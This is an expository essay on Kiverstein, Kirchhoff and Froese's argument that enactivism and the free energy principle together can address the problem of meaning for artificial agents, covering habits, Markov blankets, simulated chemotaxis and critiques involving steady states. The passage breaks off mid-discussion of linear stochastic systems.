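# Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese on the free energy principle, meaning and artificial agents

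## The problem of meaning and the enactive answer to it

The problem of meaning is how to build an artificial agent that is the source of its own needs, values and goals, so that situations are relevant to the agent and not only to the people who use it. It is an old problem in artificial intelligence (AI), and its other names include the symbol grounding problem, the frame problem and the relevance problem. John Searle illustrated the same problem in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding any Chinese.

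In *The Problem of Meaning* (2022), Julian Kiverstein, Michael Kirchhoff and Tom Froese ask whether the enactive approach and the free energy principle (FEP) can together solve the problem of meaning. The enactive approach is the view in cognitive science that mind is the activity of a self-maintaining living body dealing with its surroundings. The FEP is the claim that one can describe any system that keeps its organization as minimizing a statistical quantity called variational free energy. They argue that the FEP needs the enactive approach to explain why anything should matter to a system, and that the enactive approach needs the FEP's formal tools to model the properties a system must have to be an agent.

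Kiverstein works at the Academic Medical Center in Amsterdam, Kirchhoff at the University of Wollongong in Australia and Froese at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology in Japan. Kiverstein wrote the manuscript, and the other two gave feedback and suggested edits. Froese is a slightly surprising co-author, since he and Taguchi argued in 2019 that modelling such an agent would not solve the problem of meaning.

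### Relevance, information and concern

Daniel Dennett (1984), in *Cognitive Wheels*, told a story that shows why a machine cannot find what is relevant by going through everything it knows. A robot called R1 has the sole task of fending for itself. Its spare battery sits on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 pulls the wagon out before the bomb goes off but loses the battery anyway, because the bomb is also on the wagon. R1 knew this, but had not worked out that moving the wagon would move the bomb. So the designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its plans. It proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, then starts on a proof about how many times the wheels will turn, but the bomb explodes before it finishes. A third robot has instructions to ignore irrelevant consequences. It stands outside the room, adding thousands of them to a list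 of things to ignore, until the bomb explodes.

A faster processor would only postpone the problem. To establish that a fact is irrelevant, the robot has to examine it, and nearly everything it knows might bear on the plan. Jerry Fodor, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, posed this as an engineering question about how to program a robot to select which beliefs to re-examine once it has started on a course of action. Kiverstein and colleagues grant that a model of every possible context, spelled out in determinate properties, might solve the problem. But they doubt that anyone could write one, because living beings perceive a world that their needs and concerns have already structured, rather than neutral objects in fixed logical relations.

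This rests on a distinction between information and meaning. Kiverstein and colleagues use "information" to mean statistical correlation between the states of two systems, which is common. The bend of the metal strip in a thermostat correlates very well with the temperature of a room, yet the temperature means nothing to the thermostat. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, use the thermostat to make a related point about goals. It regulates the room towards a target, but the target belongs to whoever designed or set it. On the enactive view, a state has meaning for the system that is in it only if the system's own history, dynamics and structure give the state that meaning.

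Kiverstein and colleagues use "meaning" and "relevance" interchangeably, which joins two separable questions: how a system picks out what is relevant, and whether anything matters to it. A system could at least conceivably select well without caring about anything. A current language model, having learned from a vast amount of human writing, will readily point out that the bomb leaves the room with the wagon, and we need not suppose that it cares about the battery. Creatures with something at stake also commonly select poorly. A moth has its life to lose and still flies into the candle. The paper joins the questions because, on the enactive account, an agent brings meaning forth through a history of dealing with surroundings that its needs have structured. The answer to the first question is therefore supposed to follow from the answer to the second, and the argument has to show that it does.

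### A bacterium and a crystal

The enactive approach describes living organization in a few terms. A bacterium swimming in a sugar gradient and a salt crystal in a dry jar help illustrate them.

An organization is operationally closed when every process in it enables at least one other and is enabled by at least one other. The bacterium is operationally closed because its metabolism makes the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism from leaking away into the water. It can still take in sugar and expel waste. The crystal is not operationally closed. Each ion holds its neighbours in place, but the lattice has persisted since it formed without any process that makes or replaces ions.

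A process is precarious if it would run down without the network of processes it belongs to. If a poison stops a bacterium from making membrane, the rest of its chemistry soon fails too. A crystal can sit in a jar for a century without any such activity. A crystal in a saturated solution is a harder case, because it grows and may even fill in a chipped corner, but it persists when the growth stops. The philosopher Hans Jonas, on whom Froese and Ziemke draw heavily, wrote of an inert particle that its "enduring is mere remaining, not re-assertion of being".

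Autonomy, in the enactive sense, is operational closure under precarious conditions. The bacterium has it, but the crystal does not. A delivery robot also lacks it, even if its makers call it autonomous, because it is the same robot whether it is running or switched off. Autonomy does not require a membrane. *The Problem of Meaning* counts insect colonies as autonomous, in a footnote, although they have no material boundary. This will matter for habits, which also have no material boundary.

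Autonomy by itself is all or nothing. A system either goes on producing itself or stops, and every event it survives is as good as any other. Ezequiel Di Paolo introduced the notion of adaptivity in 2005 to explain how things can be better or worse for a system. The states that a system can survive form a region with an edge. When an adaptive system comes near enough to the edge, it distinguishes tendencies that carry it outwards from those that carry it back, and it acts to weaken or reverse the outward ones before it crosses. It can do this by changing its own states or its relation to its surroundings. The bacterium alternates between swimming straight ("running") and turning to a new heading ("tumbling"), and when conditions get worse, this rhythm changes so that it moves elsewhere before it suffers fatal damage. A crystal that falls into water, by contrast, dissolves without registering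 that things are going badly or changing course.

Sense-making is an autonomous system's evaluation of its surroundings by what they mean for its own continuation. Sugar, for example, is food only in relation to an organism that feeds on it, such as a bacterium. Water destroys the crystal, but this is not bad for the crystal, which was not doing anything that the water could frustrate. Froese and Ziemke hold that sense-making requires both autonomy and adaptivity, and they equate it with cognition. Kiverstein and colleagues draw on this literature but never use the word "sense-making". They write instead of meaning that the organism brings forth, and of "biological normativity", the organism's capacity to distinguish and regulate flows of matter and energy by how well these serve its self-production. The idea is the same, though they do not explicitly equate it with cognition.

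### From something to lose to relevance without search

With these terms in hand, the argument of Kiverstein and colleagues goes as follows.

1. The principles that explain life also explain mind. This is the thesis of life-mind continuity, and it directs anyone who wants to build a real agent to the organization of living things.
2. A living thing produces itself under precarious conditions, so it has something to lose.
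3. What it has to lose sets a norm. Events are good or bad for it according to whether they help or hinder its self-production, and this holds whatever an observer happens to think.
4. An agent with such norms, and with a history of acting on them, perceives its surroundings as already relevant. It does not have to search through neutral facts for the ones that count.

Most of the enactive answer goes back to two design principles that Froese and Ziemke proposed for AI. The first is that a system must be able to generate its own identity at some level of description. This corresponds to autonomy and gives the system something to lose. The second is that the system must be able to actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a limit on what it can survive. This corresponds to adaptivity and allows situations to be better or worse for the system by degrees, where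 autonomy alone would distinguish only between existing and not existing.

Froese and Ziemke argue that a designer can't give a system its own norms by programming them in. They discuss a robot that Domenico Parisi had fitted with two extra inputs, labelled as hunger and thirst. The inputs changed what the robot did, but in their view they only added another step between sensors and motors, and "hunger" and "thirst" remained the designer's descriptions. The norm has to come from the system's own activity, so the engineer has to create conditions under which an agent forms itself instead of building the agent directly. Froese and Ziemke call this the hard problem of enactive AI, because it appears to rule out both explicit design and artificial evolution, which needs ready-made individuals to select from.

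The step from self-production to concern is weaker than its numbered form makes it look. Froese and Ziemke concede in a footnote that it does not follow by logical necessity, and ask readers to judge it by the coherence it gives to the theory as a whole. They quote Jonas as saying that "we impute concern" to an entity that keeps itself going by constant regeneration. But observers do the imputing, and the argument works only if the concern exists without them. There is also a gap between the two papers, because in 2009 Froese and Ziemke claimed only that autonomy and adaptivity are necessary for agency with a perspective of its own, and expressly declined to call them sufficient. An engineer who hopes to get meaning by building in these two properties needs them to be sufficient, or nearly so.

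The step from norms to relevance without search has a different weakness, which Dennett's story already illustrates. R1, whose task was to fend for itself, would still pull out the bomb even if it had a real stake in its battery. Having something to lose determines which outcomes matter, but not which of a thousand facts bear on those outcomes. The bacterium hardly faces this difficulty because it can only run or tumble. For more complicated agents, Kiverstein and colleagues rely on history. An agent that has long dealt with a certain kind of situation has skills that fit it, so it does not start from a neutral inventory of facts and typically does not face problems whose terms it must first define. This is plausible for familiar situations. For unfamiliar ones, they admit in a footnote to *The Problem of Meaning* that skilled agents sometimes meet ill-defined problems, and that the relevance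 problem may then return.

### Habits in place of metabolism

Machines that physically produce themselves have proved hard to make. To get around this, Di Paolo suggested in 2003 that robots be given the means to acquire habits, as a way of life, without being made alive. Kiverstein and colleagues adopt this suggestion and want artificial agents to have sensorimotor autonomy, which is autonomy in patterns of behaviour rather than in metabolism.

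Their example is smoking a cigarette on waking. Processes in the brain, the muscles and the surroundings (the packet is on the table, the lighter is in the usual pocket) make the smoking happen, and their stability depends on the smoker doing it regularly. So the network is operationally closed. It is also precarious, since a habit dies out without practice. Yet the habit sustains itself while it harms the body. If all norms came from metabolism, a self-sustaining pattern that damages metabolism could not have norms of its own. *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, a study of addiction and bad habits, holds that habits have to operate within the limits of what the body can survive but are not determined by those limits, which leaves room for further norms. Woolford and Egbert (2022), in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, likewise allow that what is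 good for an organization of habits may be bad for the organism.

Can a machine have habits in this sense? Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, simulated a robot whose controller works like a meadow in which walkers wear paths. As the robot moves, the controller lays down records called nodes. Each node holds a sensorimotor state (the values of all sensors and motors at one moment), the direction and speed at which that state was changing, and a weight. When the robot comes back to a similar state, the nodes near it push the motors to do what they did before, and they also pull the robot towards states it has been in already. Heavier nodes have more influence. The weight *w* of a node changes over time according to

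d*w*/d*t* = −1 + 10*d*

where *d* equals 1 if the robot's present state coincides with the node's and drops steeply towards 0 as the two move apart. A node that the robot never revisits therefore fades at a steady rate. With the parameters of the model, a node gains weight only while the robot's state is within about 0.05 of it, on a scale on which every sensor and motor runs from 0 to 1.

In one experiment the robot had two wheels and two light sensors. For 100 time units a fixed rule drove it either towards a lamp or away from it, and then the controller took over. Egbert and Barandiaran moved the robot to a random place every 50 time units, and it kept approaching or avoiding the lamp for longer than the original nodes could have lasted without use. In another experiment, without any training, they seeded the controller with 5,000 nodes taken from random walks and started the robot from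 random positions. It settled into repeated patterns, which they sorted by eye into five groups. In one group, the robot traced a square with rounded corners around the light. One pattern in a different run did not last. The robot turned in a tight loop that brought it slightly nearer the light each time, until another set of nodes took control.

The closure here is real enough. Nodes produce behaviour, the behaviour keeps the nodes from fading, and if something blocks the behaviour the habit disappears. The precariousness is more doubtful, because it comes from the −1 that the designers put in the equation. Without that term an unused node would never lose weight, whereas the bacterium decays without anyone adding decay to it. Egbert and Barandiaran themselves point out that the model has no thermodynamics. They had not yet studied in detail how far a habit can adapt to preserve itself,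 and they leave open whether a single habit is enough for agency or whether agency requires a self-regulating ecology of habits.

Woolford and Egbert partly supplied the missing adaptivity. Their controller monitors how each new performance affects the stability of established behaviours and adjusts itself to keep them viable. A robot using it learned a simple object discrimination task without any external score for success. However, the experimenters had specified in advance the network of behaviours that the controller protects.

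### Whether a habit can die

Kiverstein and colleagues write that a sensorimotor network is "at risk of extinction" if the agent stops enacting it, and that such networks can ground values much as biological autonomy does. Is this risk the same kind of stake as an organism's death?

The best case for saying that a habit has something to lose starts from the enactive account of why death matters to an organism. That account depends on a form of organization in which a thing exists only as long as its own activity sustains it, not on carbon chemistry. Habits have this form too. A smoker's habit also has norms distinct from metabolic ones, since they conflict with the needs of the body. Anyone who accepts that precarious self-production gives a bacterium something to lose therefore needs a reason to deny the same of a habit.

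*Life is precious because it is precarious* (Froese 2017) offers material for such a reason by tying meaning to the mortality of an individual whose existence is unique and irreplaceable. If the smoker quits, the habit ends but the person is still there. Similarly, the simulated robot can lose one pattern and fall into another. On this view, losing a habit is a change within an individual's life, unlike death, which leaves no individual to take up something else.

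Defenders of sensorimotor autonomy can answer that the whole network of habits is at stake, rather than any single habit. For Woolford and Egbert, a sensorimotor agent is the entire structure of mutually supporting activities, and a single habit falls well short of that. Egbert and Barandiaran, in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box* (2022), interpret their robots' ecology of habits as a form of sensorimotor self. A person who lost every habit at once, including walking, talking and eating, would arguably no longer be the same agent, even if their body stayed alive. By the same reasoning, the robot's hardware could outlast the agent, as the molecules of a bacterium outlast the bacterium.

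This is a good answer, but two differences between robots and living things remain. An engineer can save a robot's nodes and weights to a file and reload them after its habits have lapsed, whereas nobody can restore a bacterium that has fallen apart. Human habits also belong to living creatures, so the smoker's craving is not evidence that habits would matter to something that had only habits. The form of organization does carry over from metabolism to habit, but Kiverstein and colleagues mostly assume, rather than argue, that the concern carries over with it. Their solution for artificial agents depends on that assumption.

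## What the free energy principle adds

The enactive approach defines autonomy and adaptivity in words, but engineers need something they can compute. Kiverstein and colleagues look for it in the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed as a theory of the brain and then extended to living things.

### Surprise and free energy

An organism occupies only a few of the states it could conceivably be in. Fish are nearly always in water, and human blood is nearly always close to 37 degrees. The states that a system keeps returning to form its attracting set, although critics dispute that organisms have a fixed one. Surprise measures how improbable a sensory state is for a system of that kind, and the surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o). This quantity is statistical, so a fish on a riverbank is in a very surprising state whatever it feels.

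Identifying a system's sensory states requires saying where the system ends. The FEP defines this boundary with a Markov blanket, a set of states that statistically separates the inside from the outside. Someone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by observing the outside, or vice versa. The blanket consists of sensory and active states. The outside influences the inside through sensory states, such as those of a bacterium's receptors, and the inside influences the outside through active states, such as those of its flagella.

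A system can't easily compute its own surprise, because it would have to add up the probability of an observation under every possible state of the world. Variational free energy avoids this sum. It depends only on the observation and on a belief that the system's internal states encode, where "belief" means no more than a probability distribution:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)] = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

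Here s is the hidden state of the surroundings, q(s) is the current belief about it, and p(o,s) is the system's model of how observations and hidden states occur together. E_q is an average weighted by the belief. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the belief is from the one that Bayes' rule would give after the observation. This divergence is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

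Suppose a bacterium's model gives a prior probability of 0.5 that sugar is near. The bacterium senses "sweet" with probability 0.8 if sugar is near and 0.2 if it is not. It therefore senses "sweet" half the time, so the surprise of "sweet" is −ln 0.5, or 0.693. If it senses "sweet" and keeps its old belief of (0.5, 0.5), its free energy is 0.916. If it adopts the belief that Bayes' rule gives, (0.8, 0.2), the divergence is zero and free energy falls to 0.693, which equals the surprise.

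No further change of belief can lower the free energy. Moving somewhere else would not help either, because in this model "not sweet" is exactly as surprising as "sweet". To get the bacterium to swim towards sugar, somebody or something has to bias the model. With a prior of 0.9 that sugar is near, the surprise of "sweet" is 0.30 and the surprise of "not sweet" is 1.35. The bacterium can then keep its free energy down by going where it senses "sweet", so its expectation of sugar works as a preference for sugar.

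### Pendulums and planners

None of this is unique to organisms. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues compare the FEP to the principle of least action in physics. They regard the FEP as a general description of anything that counts as a thing, not as a falsifiable theory of how things behave.

Two pendulum clocks hanging from a slightly movable beam come to swing in step, because each swing nudges the beam and the beam nudges the other clock. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, treat the beam as a Markov blanket between the pendulums. Each pendulum's state is a good guide to the other's, so one can describe each as inferring the other's motion. The description also fits a Watt governor, which uses spinning weights to hold a steam engine at a steady speed. Van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) point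 out in *Between pebbles and organisms* that it fits a pebble on a beach too. Presumably nothing matters to a pebble, so minimizing free energy can't, by itself, be what makes sugar matter to a bacterium.

Kirchhoff and colleagues call what the pendulums do mere active inference. In adaptive active inference, by contrast, a system models the consequences of different courses of action and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. A pendulum is bound to its present circumstances, whereas an animal that cannot swim keeps away from the edge of a river before anything has happened to it.

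Expected free energy scores a course of action, or policy, written π. In the approximate form that Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020) use in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, slightly simplified, it is

G(π) = −E_q[ln q(s|o,π) − ln q(s|π)] − E_q[ln p(o)]

where the averages run over the observations and hidden states that the agent predicts if it follows the policy. The average in the middle is the epistemic value, which is the amount the agent expects to learn about hidden states. The average of ln p(o) is the instrumental value, which is high when the agent expects the observations it prefers. Both carry a minus sign, so the best policy has the lowest G.

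Suppose the bacterium has a preference of 0.9 for "sweet" and 0.1 for "not sweet", and can go to either of two places. It expects to sense "sweet" half the time in both, so each has an instrumental value of −1.204. In the first place, the sensation depends on whether sugar is near, as before, which gives an epistemic value of 0.193. In the second, the sensation is random and reveals nothing, so the epistemic value is 0. G is therefore 1.011 for the first place and 1.204 for the second. The bacterium goes to the first place, which has the lower G because it is informative.

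This is a real difference between a bacterium and a pendulum, but it separates things that plan from things that do not. A car's route finder also compares the predicted results of several courses of action, and arriving late is not bad for it. Van Es and Kirchhoff similarly hold that operational closure and precariousness define autonomy, and that the ability to modulate exchanges with the environment is only a contingent feature of an autonomous system.

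The supposed endpoint of adaptive active inference is also odd. Kirchhoff and colleagues write that its "ultimate endgame" is to become like a Huygens' pendulum, with no uncertainty left about what to do. Their example is the sea squirt, which eats its own brain once it has attached in the right place. But a settled sea squirt still has to feed and can still die, and those are the facts enactivists care about.

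### A nest of blankets

Kiverstein and colleagues try to express closure and precariousness in terms of Markov blankets, in a proposal they call informal and schematic. Each component process of a system has its own Markov blanket. Component A enables component B when A's active states cause the sensory states in B's attracting set, which B must occupy to remain viable. If B or some other component does the same for A, the processes keep one another going. The system as a whole then produces itself and distinguishes itself from its surroundings. A bacterium's metabolism and membrane would enable each other in this way.

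The pendulums are a good test of this because they are plainly not autonomous. Through the beam, each keeps the other's sensory states within the narrow range typical of the pair, which looks like mutual enabling. But if someone clamps the beam, the clocks only fall out of step. Each keeps ticking, because neither needs the other to run. So the proposal, taken literally, captures mutual stabilization but misses precariousness.

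Kiverstein and colleagues could reply that the proposal covers only systems that engage in adaptive active inference. But requiring a system to choose its actions does not help. Kirchhoff and colleagues imagine pendulums that jump from beam to beam in search of others to synchronize with. These pendulums would select their actions by expected free energy, but would still be in no danger when swinging alone.

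A better reply would stress the word "viable". A component enables another only if it supplies what the other needs to survive, and pendulums don't need each other to survive. This gives the right answer about pendulums, but the answer doesn't come from the mathematics. An attracting set contains the states in which a system is usually found, so leaving it is improbable by definition. For a bacterium, leaving it can also be fatal. Probabilities alone don't distinguish unusual states from fatal ones, so the modeller has to know already which states are fatal.

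*The Problem of Meaning* cites van Es and Kirchhoff in support of the nested proposal, but they were more cautious. They observed that two coupled systems may disrupt each other, so coupling isn't the same as enabling. They also noted that a shingle beach is a blanketed collection of blanketed pebbles, so nesting doesn't exclude lifeless things. They did locate precariousness at the level of the whole network, because a system out of equilibrium needs continual exchange with its surroundings to stay as it is.

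Their attempt fails at the level of single components. If one process stops, the processes it enabled receive improbable sensory states and stop too, until the whole network has stopped. In real networks, by contrast, a process may have several enablers and survive the loss of one. Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the FEP can emulate "a limited version of autonomy". This is much weaker than the claim in *The Problem of Meaning* that a system engaged in adaptive active inference will maintain operational closure under precarious conditions.

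### Does a blanket presuppose the organism?

Kathryn Nave, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, has a more basic objection. Organisms continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries and their other parts. In *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), Nave argues that organisms therefore have no stable Markov blankets, and that no model with stable blankets could capture the conditions of their existence. To draw a blanket around something whose material keeps changing, a modeller must first know what organization persists through the change, but the blanket was supposed to help explain that organization.

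Raja and colleagues (2021) similarly argue that although a cell makes its membrane, a system's internal states do not make its Markov blanket. The blanket is a statistical partition, and it would still exist if someone else had put the boundary there.

Kiverstein and colleagues reply that they agree with both descriptions of living things. Nave calls organisms unstable structures that only their own activity stabilizes, and this is what the enactive approach means by autonomy. Kiverstein and colleagues then repeat the nested proposal as a way to model autonomy. This does not answer the objection, because nobody disputed that organisms are autonomous, and the proposal starts from a list of components that already have blankets and attracting sets. The model leaves out where the components come from and how the network replaces them.

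The objection is close to decisive if the FEP has to explain self-production, but Markov blankets may still be useful if the enactive approach supplies that explanation and the FEP only describes an organization the modeller has already identified. Kiverstein and colleagues mostly want the FEP to have this descriptive role, though they also call self-production a "result" of adaptive active inference, which suggests that the FEP is supposed to explain it.

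Nave has since extended the criticism to the whole framework in a book, *A Drive to Survive* (2025). Its target, according to Penguin Random House's description, is the idea that a living system must consistently show the same "most likely" pattern of activity to survive. According to The Transmitter's *Is our intelligence rooted in how living organisms are organized?*, Nave finds more promise in constraint closure, the idea that the structures that channel an organism's processes, such as membranes and enzymes, depend on one another for their upkeep. Constraint closure resembles operational closure, but it starts with the work of maintenance, which the statistical description leaves out.

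### A simulated bacterium

The main example in *The Problem of Meaning* is a simulation that Tschantz and colleagues built to study how an agent can learn a model that is good for action without learning everything about its environment. They did not intend it as a realistic account of bacteria. The agent moves around a chemical source. At each step it observes a positive gradient if it faces the source and a negative one otherwise. It then runs one unit forward or tumbles to a random new heading. It starts with random beliefs about how running and tumbling change the gradient, and has to learn better ones.

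Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. Some agents minimized expected free energy, some maximized only instrumental value, some maximized only epistemic value, and some acted at random. Each combination of strategy and training length produced 300 learned models. In the test, every agent started 400 units from the source and had 1,000 steps to approach it, without further learning. All of them now chose actions by minimizing expected free energy, so any difference would come from what they had learned.

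Agents that had learned by minimizing expected free energy needed the least training and consistently finished close to the source. After 4,000 steps of learning, 36% of the purely instrumental agents still showed no chemotaxis, meaning they got less than 50 units closer to the source. All the agents that had used other strategies showed at least some chemotaxis, including those that had learned from random actions. Tschantz and colleagues examined one of the failed agents and found that it always tumbled. It wrongly believed that tumbling was more likely than running to keep it in a positive gradient, and it never corrected this belief because it never ran.

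Epistemic value can break this circle. An agent that had a similar false belief but minimized expected free energy tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had little left to learn from tumbling. Then it tried running and found that this worked. The simulation is good evidence that combining goals with curiosity helps an agent learn, but weaker evidence for expected free energy in particular, since random exploration also prevented complete failure. In a separate experiment with many more possible states, however, epistemic exploration produced considerably more accurate models than random exploration.

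### Who set the preferences?

*The Problem of Meaning* concludes that an artificial agent could have an "intrinsic norm" in the requirement to keep its expected free energy as low as possible. In the simulation, however, Tschantz and colleagues set the norm by giving the agents a preference, in the form of a prior belief that positive gradients were more likely. When they reversed this preference, the goal-directed agents learned mostly about running down the gradient, away from the source, and were no worse off for it. The imperative to minimize expected free energy was the same in both versions, and it gave the agents no preferred direction until the designers supplied one. The designers also chose a weight of 1/10 for instrumental value, to keep it in the same range as epistemic value.

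A bacterium that fled from sugar would starve, so its survival depends on its preferences, but nothing in the simulated agent makes one preference better for it than another. This difference remains even though a defender could say that real bacteria do not choose their preferences either, since evolution made them prefer sugar. Tschantz and colleagues mention evolution and learning as possible sources of preferences.

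The preference doesn't come from habit either, the supposed source of norms in sensorimotor autonomy. Kiverstein and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept for modelling sensorimotor autonomy, though not biological autonomy. But a habit dies out without practice, as unused nodes do in Egbert and Barandiaran's robot controller. In the chemotaxis model, the agent retains what it has learned about running however long it tumbles, and its preference for positive gradients never changes. The agent is adaptive in that it changes its behaviour to get what it prefers, but it has no self-sustaining network to protect. It also looks only one step ahead, although *The Problem of Meaning* characterizes adaptive active inference by its extended sequences of actions.

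Kiverstein and colleagues read changes in the simulated agent's free energy as a signal of how well it is faring. If free energy is falling, things are going well and the agent should carry on. If it is rising, or if action fails to reduce it, the agent may be in trouble. They connect this to research that models valence, the positive or negative charge of an emotional state, as the rate at which free energy changes. On their reading, the agent uses this feedback to switch between running and tumbling, and so shows adaptivity.

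That reading adds something to the simulation. The algorithm of Tschantz and colleagues scores each action by the free energy expected at the next step, but it does not calculate how free energy has changed over time. One could add that calculation, but the signal would still depend on the preferences in the model, so a bacterium with reversed preferences could register steady improvement until it starved. Free energy also falls when an agent comes to understand its situation, even a bad one. In the sugar example with a prior of 0.5, sensing "not sweet" and revising the belief to fit lowers free energy from 0.916 to 0.693, the same drop as for "sweet".

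### The relevance problem returns

An anonymous reviewer of *The Problem of Meaning* raised a further difficulty. An agent that minimizes expected free energy has to choose from an open-ended range of policies. It can examine only a small part of that range, so it needs a way to find the part worth examining. Dennett's robots have the same problem in deciding which facts to consider.

Kiverstein and colleagues concede that most active inference models have used a set of options fixed in advance, which avoids the question. Precision, which expresses how confident the agent is about the sensory consequences of a policy, guides the choice only by ranking the options in that set. Kiverstein and colleagues compare its effect to attention.

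Tschantz and colleagues decided what was relevant to the agent in their chemotaxis model before it began to act, by choosing what to include in the model. The agent has two actions and two possible observations. A complete model would have included the agent's position and heading, the location of the source and a map of concentrations. They left all of this out and kept only whether the local gradient was positive, and they acknowledge that they designed the model to be this simple.

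Within those limits, preferences did direct learning. The agents that minimized expected free energy learned a great deal about running in positive gradients and much less about the other three combinations of action and gradient. They built less accurate models overall than the purely epistemic agents but needed less training to reach the source. This gives some support to the enactive claim that an agent with norms need not examine everything, although these agents had only four combinations to examine.

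For richer settings, Kiverstein and colleagues fall back on habit, since an agent's history of skilled activity should already have narrowed its options. For the ill-defined problems that remain, they suggest in a footnote that the agent will find a solution largely through epistemic actions. They then ask how the agent would limit the solutions it tries. They leave this question for further research, but point to active inference models of curiosity and insight that partly address it.

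Curiosity alone will not limit what an agent considers. Dennett's second robot was reducing its uncertainty when it worked out how many times the wagon's wheels would turn, even though this didn't help with its task. Instrumental value is supposed to steer an agent towards information that serves its goals, but the agent must first predict which information will do so. For a robot in an unfamiliar room, this is the original problem of deciding what is relevant.

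## Two objections: history and asymmetry

In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein and colleagues answer two objections to the mathematics behind the FEP. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argued in 2022 that a system in a steady state can't have the kind of history that adaptivity requires. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues found that the FEP's equations fit a simple class of systems only when agent and environment influence each other symmetrically. Alexander Tschantz and Christopher Buckley, who co-wrote that critique with them, had also helped to build the simulated bacterium.

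### A cat in a steady state

Kiverstein and colleagues take the FEP to model organisms as systems that tend towards a non-equilibrium steady state (NESS), in which energy flows through a system while the probabilities of its states stay constant. For example, a cat might only sleep, hunt and eat. Every hour it has a 60% chance of moving on to the next activity in this cycle, a 20% chance of going back to the previous one and a 20% chance of continuing the current one. In the long run each activity has a probability of one third. But the cat is not at equilibrium, because it goes round the cycle more often in one direction than in the other, and it needs food to keep this up.

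The cat is also ergodic, which means that over a long enough period, the share of time it spends on an activity equals the chance of finding it doing that activity at a random moment. Its past soon becomes almost no help in predicting what it is doing. If the cat is asleep at noon, the probabilities of sleeping, hunting and eating are 0.325, 0.350 and 0.325 by four o'clock, and each is within 0.0001 of a third by ten o'clock.

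A frog that lives for ten years and was a tadpole for three months spent 2.5% of its life as a tadpole, but the chance of finding the adult frog in that state is zero. Metamorphosis is one of the critics' examples of historical change, along with embryonic development, symbiosis and skill learning.

### Learning to drive

Historical change, in the critics' sense, alters what a system can do and the laws by which it changes, as well as its state. When someone learns to drive, the pedals and mirrors become things they act with, and drifting out of a lane becomes a mistake. Before the lessons, the person's possible states did not include these, even as improbable ones.

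The critics connect this to the definition of adaptivity, which requires a system heading for the limit of what it can survive to change course. If the laws governing its changes of state stayed fixed, it would continue past that limit. An adaptive act must therefore change something in the laws, such as a constraint, the coupling to the environment or even the set of variables. The constant probabilities of a NESS hold only while the laws stay the same, so a system can't act adaptively and remain in a NESS.

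A bacterium's change of course does not by itself show that the laws governing it have changed. Real bacteria adjust the sensitivity of their receptors as they swim, and a modeller can treat that sensitivity as one more variable that changes under fixed laws. Those laws then produce the change of course. Learning to drive supports the critics much better, because nobody could list in advance every variable that a person's life might come to involve. Even with such a list, a steady state would require people to lose the ability to drive as often as they gain it.

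Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argued that the two theories, as they stood, made incompatible assumptions. They did not claim to have proved that the theories could never be reconciled, and they allowed that a version of the FEP without the steady state might change this.

### Does metastability carry history?

Kiverstein and colleagues agree that adaptivity happens in critical transitions, in which the dynamics of organism and environment reorganize. They think this appears to conflict with the FEP only because the FEP covers so many systems. It covers two pendulums that keep each other in step, where the past is irrelevant, but it also covers systems that plan. A system that plans has to balance pursuing its goals against exploring, and exploring temporarily raises free energy.

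They argue that striking this balance requires metastable dynamics. The parts of a metastable system tend both to act independently and to coordinate, so the system keeps forming and dissolving patterns. It moves between them without a push from outside and never settles into one. Kiverstein and colleagues suggest that rigid behaviour, as in obsessive compulsive disorder, occurs when these dynamics weaken.

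But a system can wander in this way without having a history. The imaginary cat also changes activity without an outside push and never settles, yet its past soon makes no difference. The critics had already considered a similar reply, that an organism's life is one long steady state in which it switches between "micro-regimes", or smaller patterns of activity. They accepted that this could cover switches between routine activities, such as driving to work and then making coffee, but not learning to drive in the first place, because a new activity changes which micro-regimes there are. Kiverstein and colleagues come close to this reply when they write that metastable systems, on average, revisit their attracting states.

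The critics also considered a looser version, in which only the micro-regimes are steady and the set of them can change. They objected that the FEP would then explain nothing about the transitions, including what triggers them and what norms guide the organism through them. For an enactivist, adaptivity happens in these transitions. Kiverstein and colleagues acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody had yet built formal models of adaptive active inference with metastable dynamics.

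Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese do have an example in the simulated bacterium, which switches between running and tumbling by itself. After training, this switching isn't historical in the required sense, because the agent has the same two actions throughout and what it has learned no longer changes. The past does matter during training, as the agent that only ever tumbled illustrates, so the simulation contains path dependence but no new possibilities.

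The training phase also gives Kiverstein and colleagues a better argument than metastability does. During training, the agent's beliefs are still changing, so it is not in a steady state, yet the algorithm works. Choosing actions by expected free energy evidently doesn't require a NESS, but deriving the FEP in the form that *The Problem of Meaning* uses does.

### Rooms, boilers and one-way influence

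Aguilera and colleagues tested that derivation on the simplest systems that can be out of equilibrium. In a linear stochastic system, the rate at which each variable changes is a weighted sum of how far all the variables are from their resting values, plus random noise:

d*z*/d*t* = *J*(*z* − *ρ*) + *ω*

Here *z* lists the variables, *ρ* their resting values, *J* the weights and *ω* the noise. Aguilera and colleagues divided the variables into external, sensory, active and internal ones, and kept the influences between different variables weak. External variables could not act directly on active or internal ones, and internal variables could not act directly on sensory or external ones. They chose linear systems because these allow exact calculation, and because they thought assumptions that fail in such simple cases were unlikely to hold in more complex ones.

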